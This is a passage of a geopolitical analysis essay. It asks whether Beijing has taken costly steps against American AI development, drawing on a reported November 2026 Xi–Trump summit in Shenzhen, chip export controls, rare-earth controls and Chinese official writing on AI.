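Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi spoke one cooperative sentence about AI, on preventing safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. On Taiwan, he told the Americans to do the right thing and avoid a major setback in relations. The account also reports that Trump said the United States does not support independence for Taiwan, much as Clinton had in Shanghai in 1998. Xi raised both subjects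 at the same meeting but gave a warning only about Taiwan, which is decent evidence that Beijing still treats Taiwan as the issue on which it wants to look determined.

After the meeting Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Reports of these talks often use the word "superintelligence," but CCTV reported that Trump had ordered the American government in September to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence." The talks known as the Super Intelligence Dialogue may therefore concern ordinary AI.

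### Has Beijing done anything costly?

A government risks very little by issuing warnings or publishing essays. China fired missiles near Taiwan's ports in 1996, but it has done nothing comparable in public to stop American AI development.

The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the 2026 Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance noted in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi met Trump anyway, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for better relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China kept the summit despite a measure aimed directly at its AI industry, whereas in 1995 it suspended arms talks and canceled official visits because Washington had given one man a visa.

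Beijing may have decided that a trade agreement was worth more than a protest, or expected its companies to get around the new restrictions. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the meeting. China had used economic pressure in October 2025, when it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It suspended the controls after a trade truce. Announcing them was a costly signal, since China risked losing customers and a wider trade war. But the controls were part of a broad dispute over tariffs and technology, so they are weak evidence of how much China would risk to stop a superintelligence.

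China could also have acted in secret. A covert attack on a training run might never become public, and Washington might have its own reasons to keep it quiet. The lack of a public signal is therefore better evidence of what Beijing wants Washington to believe than of everything Beijing has done.

China is trying to catch up. Zhong, writing on *Qiushi*'s website after the OpenAI incident, accepted that people could lose control of AI but insisted that refusing to develop or use it was never the answer. Zhou described AI as the high ground that every major power is trying to seize.

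This suggests Beijing would rather have the capability than depend on threats, but most governments would make the same choice if they could. Catching up brings economic benefits and carries less risk of war than making threats. It also reduces what China would lose if the United States reached superintelligence first. A government can keep the option of making threats while it builds, so its investment in AI does not prove that it would back down in a crisis.

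China's choice may depend on whether it can still catch up. If tighter chip controls slowed its companies enough to widen the gap from months to years, the argument about regime survival would become more convincing. Delaney thinks Russia may already have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it has no other way to compete.
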